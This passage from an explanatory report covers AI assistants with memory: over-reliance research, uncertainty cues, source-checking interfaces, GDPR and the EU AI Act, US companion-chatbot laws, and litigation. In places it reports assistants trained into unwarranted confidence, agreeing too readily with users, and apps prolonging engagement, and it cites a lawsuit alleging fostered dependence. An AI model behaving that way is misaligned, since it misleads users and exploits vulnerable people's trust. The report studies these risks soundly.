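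### Helping users catch wrong answers

An assistant can discourage over-reliance by expressing uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

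These warnings help only if the assistant is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that current models do not express uncertainty reliably. They also cite evidence that people who rate replies during training tend to prefer confident ones, correct or not. A company that trains its assistant on those ratings may therefore be teaching it to sound surer than it should.

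Another approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts the habit of accepting whatever the AI suggests, for example by having people give their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people. These versions reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation alongside the AI's recommendation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. If a company lets users switch such prompts off, the people who most need them may do so.

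The prompts also take time on every answer but help only when the answer is wrong. Suppose that a prompt adds *C* minutes per answer, a share *p* of answers are wrong, and each uncaught error costs *L* minutes. If the prompt raises the share of errors the user catches by *g*, it saves time on average when

*g* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

If a prompt takes one minute, the error rate is 5% and each error wastes an hour, the prompt saves time overall only if *g* exceeds one-third. At a 1% error rate, it would take more time than it saved even if it caught every error. But if each error wastes ten hours, the prompt saves time at a 1% error rate once *g* exceeds one-sixth. Such prompts therefore make more sense before a user changes her medication than before she picks a restaurant. They may also become less effective with repetition, as permission prompts seem to.

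Making sources easy to check seems less intrusive, but the results are mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in an AI's answers about scholarly papers with supporting evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less with the interface than without it (*d* = 0.44), but neither their reliance nor their confidence changed significantly. A study this small could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Still, a company with these results would have lost some of its users' trust without clearly improving how they used the answers.

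*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that showing supporting passages also made answers seem more trustworthy, but only for factual or technical questions. For subjective questions, people largely ignored the passages. Many also trusted an objectively worse answer if it was clearer or more detailed. Links to sources may therefore have little effect in conversations about relationships and careers, where memory gives an assistant the most personal material to use. None of the experiments on uncertainty, forcing or sources tested an assistant that had accumulated information about its users over months.

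### Rights over a stored profile

Data-protection law is the law that applies most directly to memory in general assistants. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an assistant's memories are usually kept in storage that the company can search, much like a conventional customer database. Rights to see, correct and delete personal data are therefore easier to apply to memories than to the weights of a trained model.

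The European Union's GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date. It gives people the right to have mistakes corrected, to obtain a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, to have it deleted. The California Consumer Privacy Act also includes a right to correction, and it counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. In Loomba and Leong's example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant wrongly concludes that the allergy is gone. The California law can cover that conclusion even though the user never stated it.

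These rights don't guarantee that a correction will work technically, as the failed edits in Goel and colleagues' tests show. They also do little about over-reliance, because even a profile that is accurate, lawfully stored and open to inspection can lead a model to agree with the user too readily.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems in any product. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. A separate ban covers systems that distort behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

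The article does not mention memory, but it could apply to a general assistant that used what it remembered about someone's debt to push them into a ruinous loan. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. That probably excludes many tactics that researchers have measured, such as a companion app keeping a user talking for another minute and a half. However, the Act's introductory text recognizes harm that accumulates over time, which could matter for someone who faces the same tactic every night. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so a regulator would have to connect it to a listed one.

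### Companion-chatbot laws in New York and California

New York and California have passed laws aimed at chatbots that simulate relationships. The table describes them as enacted.

| | New York (General Business Law, Article 47) | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| What it covers | Systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Chatbots with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions |
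| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled, plus a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | The operator must have a protocol for detecting risk and referring users to crisis services | The operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
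| Enforcement | The state attorney general | Lawsuits by people the violation has injured |

Memory is only one part of New York's definition of a companion, so an assistant that remembers a user's job but never asks how she feels would fall outside it. The law also excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. That exclusion doesn't clearly cover ChatGPT, since some people use it for company. Whether either law covers a general assistant may therefore depend on how the assistant behaves and how people use it.

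Neither law limits what a chatbot may remember. For most adults, the laws' main protection is a reminder that they are talking to a machine. This may not reduce reliance, since an AI label lowered trust but not influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. But the experiment labeled only a single reply, so repeated reminders during a long conversation might work differently. The laws' crisis protocols address a more immediate danger and don't depend on changing how people feel about the chatbot.

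### Inquiries and lawsuits

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, with a focus on children and teenagers. The seven included OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, which also make general assistants. The commission asked how the companies test for harm, make money from engagement, and use personal information from conversations. The last two questions relate directly to memory. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the orders did not require companies to change their products.

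Courts may have to consider memory more closely. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in a California court (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence through features including persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and excessive agreement. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death in its response that November.

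The research can't settle such a claim. The month-long British trial found little average effect of memory on attachment, but all its participants were adults, so it provides little evidence about teenagers in crisis.
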